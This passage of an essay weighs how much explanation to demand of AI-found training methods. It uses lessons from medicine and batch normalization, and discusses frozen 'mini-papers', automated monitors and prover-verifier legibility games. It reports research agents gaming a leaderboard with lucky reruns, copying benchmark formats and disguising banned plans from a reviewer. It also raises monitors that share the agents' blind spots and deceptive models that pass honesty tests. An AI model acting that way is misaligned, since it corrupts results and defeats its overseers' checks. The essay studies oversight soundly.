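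Hill's test still applies to the process that produced the design. Engineers know from experience how human tricks tend to fail, for instance because the inventor tuned the baseline too little or tested at only one depth. That experience helps them judge an agent's design only if agents fail in similar ways, and the agents may change with every new model. This is a reason to test AI-found designs more widely, but not yet to demand an explanation of each one.

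The practical argument carries over more directly, because agents make some demands cheaper to meet. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, and they paid human researchers $150. At those rates, 20 hours of work on ablations would cost $80 instead of $3,000, plus the computing costs of the training runs. An ablation that was worth requiring of a human team only when the method was important may be worth requiring of an agent every time. The same rule, that a check should be worth its cost, can therefore justify a stricter demand for AI-found designs without any prejudice against machines.

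### Medicine without mechanisms

Defenders of unexplained methods often point to medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for about half a century, but researchers are still unsure why it works. Good clinical trials can show that a drug helps even when the theory behind it is incomplete or wrong.

Doctors have also done harm by trusting explanations. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. A rule that required only a plausible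 mechanism would have allowed both treatments and might have kept lithium from patients.

Regulators can approve drugs whose mechanisms are unknown partly because drugs must first pass strict trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. In deep learning, a trick with promising results can become a library default without passing a comparable test. Drug trials can also count deaths, which patients care about directly, while a benchmark score is often a proxy for what people want. So the comparison with medicine supports using unexplained tricks only if they pass tests at least somewhat like clinical trials.

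People have used readable models to catch a kind of mistake that accuracy tests can miss. In one project, a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read, so they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records would have had the same pattern.

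### Four demands applied to the record

A rule for AI-found designs can first be tested on human tricks, whose outcomes are now known. Suppose that in 2015 the field had adopted one of four requirements for making any trick a default: readable code; ablations plus a test on another task or in another codebase; a reason the inventors wrote down before seeing any results; or a tested explanation.

The delays in the last column come from the dates of the first explanations that engineers could use to make predictions.

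| Trick | Readable code | Ablations and transfer tests | Written reason | Tested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Let through | Let through, as a 2.3-fold speedup instead of a 14-fold one | Let through with a false reason | Delayed 5 years for residual networks |
| Warmup | Let through | Let through, after an extra run or two | Let through, with a partly correct reason for large batches | Delayed 3 years for Transformers, and 9 for choosing its length |
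| Residual scaling | Let through | Delayed about a year, until a second team used it | Delayed until someone supplied a reason | Delayed 3 years for image networks and 9 for Transformers |
| Transformer changes that failed retesting | Let through | Mostly stopped | Let through if someone wrote a reason | Stopped |

Requiring readable code would not have stopped any of the tricks on this list, since each is a few lines that any engineer in the field could follow. Readable code is still worth requiring because the other demands depend on it. Nobody can remove one part of a method without knowing what the parts are. Wen, Hall and colleagues could trace one of Sophia's problems to poorly shuffled text because they could examine the original code.

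Requiring ablations and transfer tests would have worked best for the tricks humans found. Under that requirement, batch normalization would have been accepted in 2015, and we would have known how much of the reported speedup came from the other changes made alongside it. Most of the tricks that later failed would have been rejected. The tests need to involve people other than the inventors, because the inventors of the failed tricks had already reported good results.

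This demand can also lead to mistakes. Hyper-connections did badly in the 2026 retest by Zhao and colleagues, yet DeepSeek stabilized them and put them in its V4 models. A rule that banned every method after one failed transfer test might have ended that work. It would be better to approve a method only for the conditions in which it has passed a test. A residual scaling factor of 0.1 that passed at 100 blocks would then be approved for 100 blocks, and an engineer who wanted to use it at 1,000 would have to test it again.

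A passed test can also mean little if the test is weak. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. One of their checks measured how well the model followed instructions, using 200 prompts. Scores on this check fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed, because with so few prompts the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged. Anyone who demands tests should therefore also say how large a harm the tests must be able to detect.

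Requiring a tested explanation would have delayed the use of helpful methods. Engineers building residual networks would have had to do without batch normalization's speedup until 2020, and SwiGLU would still be unavailable. The delays might have been even longer than those in the table, because researchers study the methods that people use. Santurkar and colleagues tested the covariate-shift account after batch normalization already had thousands of citations. If nobody had been allowed to use it, fewer people would have had a reason to find out why it worked. Allowing a method in research but not in products would reduce this problem, although many of the failures that prompt explanations appear only in large systems.

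Requiring designs to be predictable is less demanding than requiring a full explanation, but as a general rule it would still block almost all designs. Van Stein and colleagues work on well-studied optimization algorithms, and according to them, current methods still cannot predict how even these will perform on problems nobody has tried. A narrower requirement can work, such as predicting how the learning rate should change when an engineer doubles a network's depth.

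### Reasons that could turn out wrong

Requiring a written reason would have done little good, because such a rule encourages people to produce reasons whether or not they are true. Ioffe and Szegedy had a clear, plausible explanation for batch normalization, but it was wrong. Szegedy and colleagues would have had to come up with a reason for residual scaling. Shazeer would have failed for admitting that he had no explanation for his gated layers, while the inventors of less useful changes could have passed with a plausible explanation.

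The demand becomes much stronger if the inventors also have to name a result that would count against their reason. Ioffe and Szegedy could have written that if steadier inputs cause the benefit, adding random shifts after normalization should remove most of it. Santurkar and colleagues ran that experiment in 2018 on a standard network and a small public dataset. Ioffe and Szegedy could have run it in 2015, found evidence against their explanation, and published batch normalization with only its measured gains.

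This version of the demand wouldn't delay useful methods by much, because inventors would only have to describe an experiment that could prove their explanation wrong. The explanation wouldn't have to be right, and someone else could run the experiment. Inventors should also be allowed to write "We have no explanation", so that other researchers know the question is open.

### Mini-papers frozen before results

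Chen and colleagues have already required written reasons in automated research. Before an agent could train a model with a new method, it had to write a "mini-paper" covering the motivation, related work with at least five references, the exact objective, the data and how the agent would construct it, the training settings, and a declaration that the method broke no rules. The system then froze the text under a permanent identifier and published it with the result, so the agent couldn't change its reasons afterwards.

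Two automated monitors checked the submission. One read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied a stronger model's answers or had a larger model generate training data. The other compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper omitted something a reader would need to reproduce the run. Any edit to approved code required a new review, and the evaluator scored only approved methods.

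This is stricter than the documentation of most human tricks. It gives readers good grounds to believe that the description matches the code and that the stated reason came before the score. A check for missing details might even have caught the shuffling problem in the Sophia comparison, if the monitor had treated shuffling as important enough to mention.

The system can't guarantee that the reason is correct. An agent in 2015 could have written a perfect mini-paper about internal covariate shift, with matching code, and both monitors should have approved it. Freezing the text also protects less than it would in a single experiment, because the agents shared a leaderboard and tried roughly 150 methods per run. An agent writing one of the later mini-papers could see how most of the earlier ideas had scored. It couldn't revise an explanation after seeing its own result, but it could keep submitting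 new methods with new explanations until one scored well.

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, confirming 39 among the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, came in the top three of its leaderboard.

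These numbers are fairly reassuring, but they include only the cheating that the monitors found. The code monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it was checking, so it may have missed the same things they did. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might manipulate the evaluation.

The agents' mini-papers could easily include the stronger kind of reason. For example, the mini-paper for the deception method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing" argued that pairing true and false statements would make the model respond to the truth of the statement, instead of learning to contradict whatever a prompt adds. If that is right, an ablation that removes the prompts with true statements from the training data should make the model start to "correct" true statements as well. If it didn't,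 the method might still work, but the agent's explanation would be in doubt. The listed sections of a mini-paper don't include one for such predictions, although the agents sometimes stated expectations anyway.

### Training agents to be legible

People can also try to train AI systems to produce work that is easier to check. At the end of their study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest "legibility training" for future research agents, but they don't say what it would involve. The closest existing method is the prover-verifier game, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

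In the game, a prover model solves a problem and writes out its reasoning, and a less capable verifier model reads the solution and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Sometimes the prover is given a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for making a wrong answer look convincing. Training the verifier on both honest and sneaky solutions makes it harder to fool. The honest prover then has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from convincing wrong ones.

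Suppose the problem asks how many eggs are left after a cook buys three boxes of 12 and breaks five. An honest solution multiplies 3 by 12 and subtracts 5 to get 31. A sneaky one might add "the five remaining eggs" to get 41. If the verifier learns to check each step against the question, it will reject the sneaky solution, and the honest prover will benefit from writing out its steps.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, state the goal as two conditions. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to problem x:

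- **Completeness:** if the prover's own solution z is correct, then v(x, z) = 1.
- **Soundness:** if any solution z′ is incorrect, whoever wrote it, then v(x, z′) = 0.

Soundness is the harder condition. It covers every possible wrong argument, including those no prover has tried yet, so training can only approximate it.

According to Kim and Lee, the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained for both correctness and legibility solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

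Whether legibility is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose acting on a correct answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses k. The more accurate model gets 80 of 100 answers right, so a user who can't check them ends up with 80 − 20k. The legible model gets 60 right, and a user with a perfect verifier acts only on those and gains 60. The legible model is therefore better if k is greater than 1, meaning a mistake loses more than a success gains. Real verifiers also make mistakes, which raises the threshold.

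Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work. They first trained a solver only to be correct. Then they trained a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions into a form a verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answers. They proved that in the ideal outcome of this game, the translator always keeps the answer and meets the two conditions above. In their experiments on school mathematics, the solver's solutions were right on 57.0% of the problems before translation and 56.9% after. The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. A single model trained in a way similar to the original game got only 22.3% of the problems right.

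These models were small, with 7 billion weights for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. The comparison may also exaggerate the tax, because the single model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. They saw the translated solutions become shorter and better structured, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

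Neither game works for research methods without changes, because both need problems with known answers so that the trainer can tell which solutions are wrong. For a new optimizer, the answer would be the outcome of a training run, which takes far more computation than looking up the solution to a school problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that future versions will need few or no known answers.

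A subtler problem is that the verifier judges whether the answer is right, not whether the reasoning is true. In one possible game, agents propose training tricks and argue that they will work, and the verifier predicts whether they do. An agent that proposed batch normalization and defended it with internal covariate shift would earn full marks, because the trick works. A translator might make this worse, because it has to keep the solver's final answer but not the solver's reasoning. It could learn to write the sort of rationalization that Zerilli and colleagues describe in people.

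Trainers could reduce this problem by having the verifier judge narrower claims. They could ask what will happen if noise is added after the normalization layer or half the training data is removed, rather than whether a trick will lower the loss. An agent could then earn a high score only if its explanation led a weaker model to the right predictions. Each question would need its own experiment, but the training would reward explanations for being useful rather than for accompanying a method that happens to work.

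### Scaling the demand to the stakes

Many people would say that how legible a design must be depends on what could go wrong. If an AI-found optimizer is no faster than AdamW, a company has wasted a training run and can go back to AdamW. If a recipe for making a model honest has only taught it to pass honesty tests, the company may deploy a deceptive model and find out much later. In the calculation above, k is small for the optimizer but could be enormous for the honesty recipe.

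The comparison with medicine shows that the need for an explanation depends on more than the stakes. Psychiatric drugs matter a great deal to the people who take them, but doctors can use lithium without knowing how it works because they can observe whether patients get better. An explanation matters most when the stakes are high and no test can measure the real outcome in time. The recipes found by Chen and colleagues partly fit that description. They chose the ten kinds of bad behaviour they studied in part because public benchmarks exist for them. But they describe the benchmarks as proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

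One good objection to scaling the demand in this way is that people can't always tell which methods affect safety. An engineer might choose a weight decay only to lower the loss, and still change how much the model later learns from safety training. Another is that companies would have an incentive to label a method as a mere speedup if that meant fewer checks.

A more serious objection is that the rule could slow down safety work without slowing anything else. Chen and colleagues expect that work on alignment may progress more slowly than work on capabilities, because feedback on dangerous behaviour is harder to get. If optimizers needed only a transfer test while safety methods had to wait years for a tested explanation, companies would train more capable models with older safety methods, which may be no better explained and could work less well.

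The demand may also be impossible to meet where people want it most. Researchers test an explanation by comparing its predictions with what happens. If nobody can observe whether a very capable model is secretly deceptive, they can't directly test an explanation of why a method prevents deception. They can test it on smaller models they have deliberately made deceptive, but then they must assume that larger models work the same way.

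These objections are stronger against a rule that forbids people to use a method until someone has explained it than against a rule that limits how far people may rely on it. Suppose a company has an AI-found recipe that appears to make its model more honest, but nobody knows why. Under the second rule, the company could use the recipe immediately if careful tests found no harm. It could not cite the recipe as a reason to reduce monitoring, give the model more access or skip another safeguard until an explanation of the recipe had correctly predicted the results of new experiments, including some run by people outside the company. Useful methods would not have to wait years, and a false explanation like the one for batch normalization would leave the other safeguards in place.
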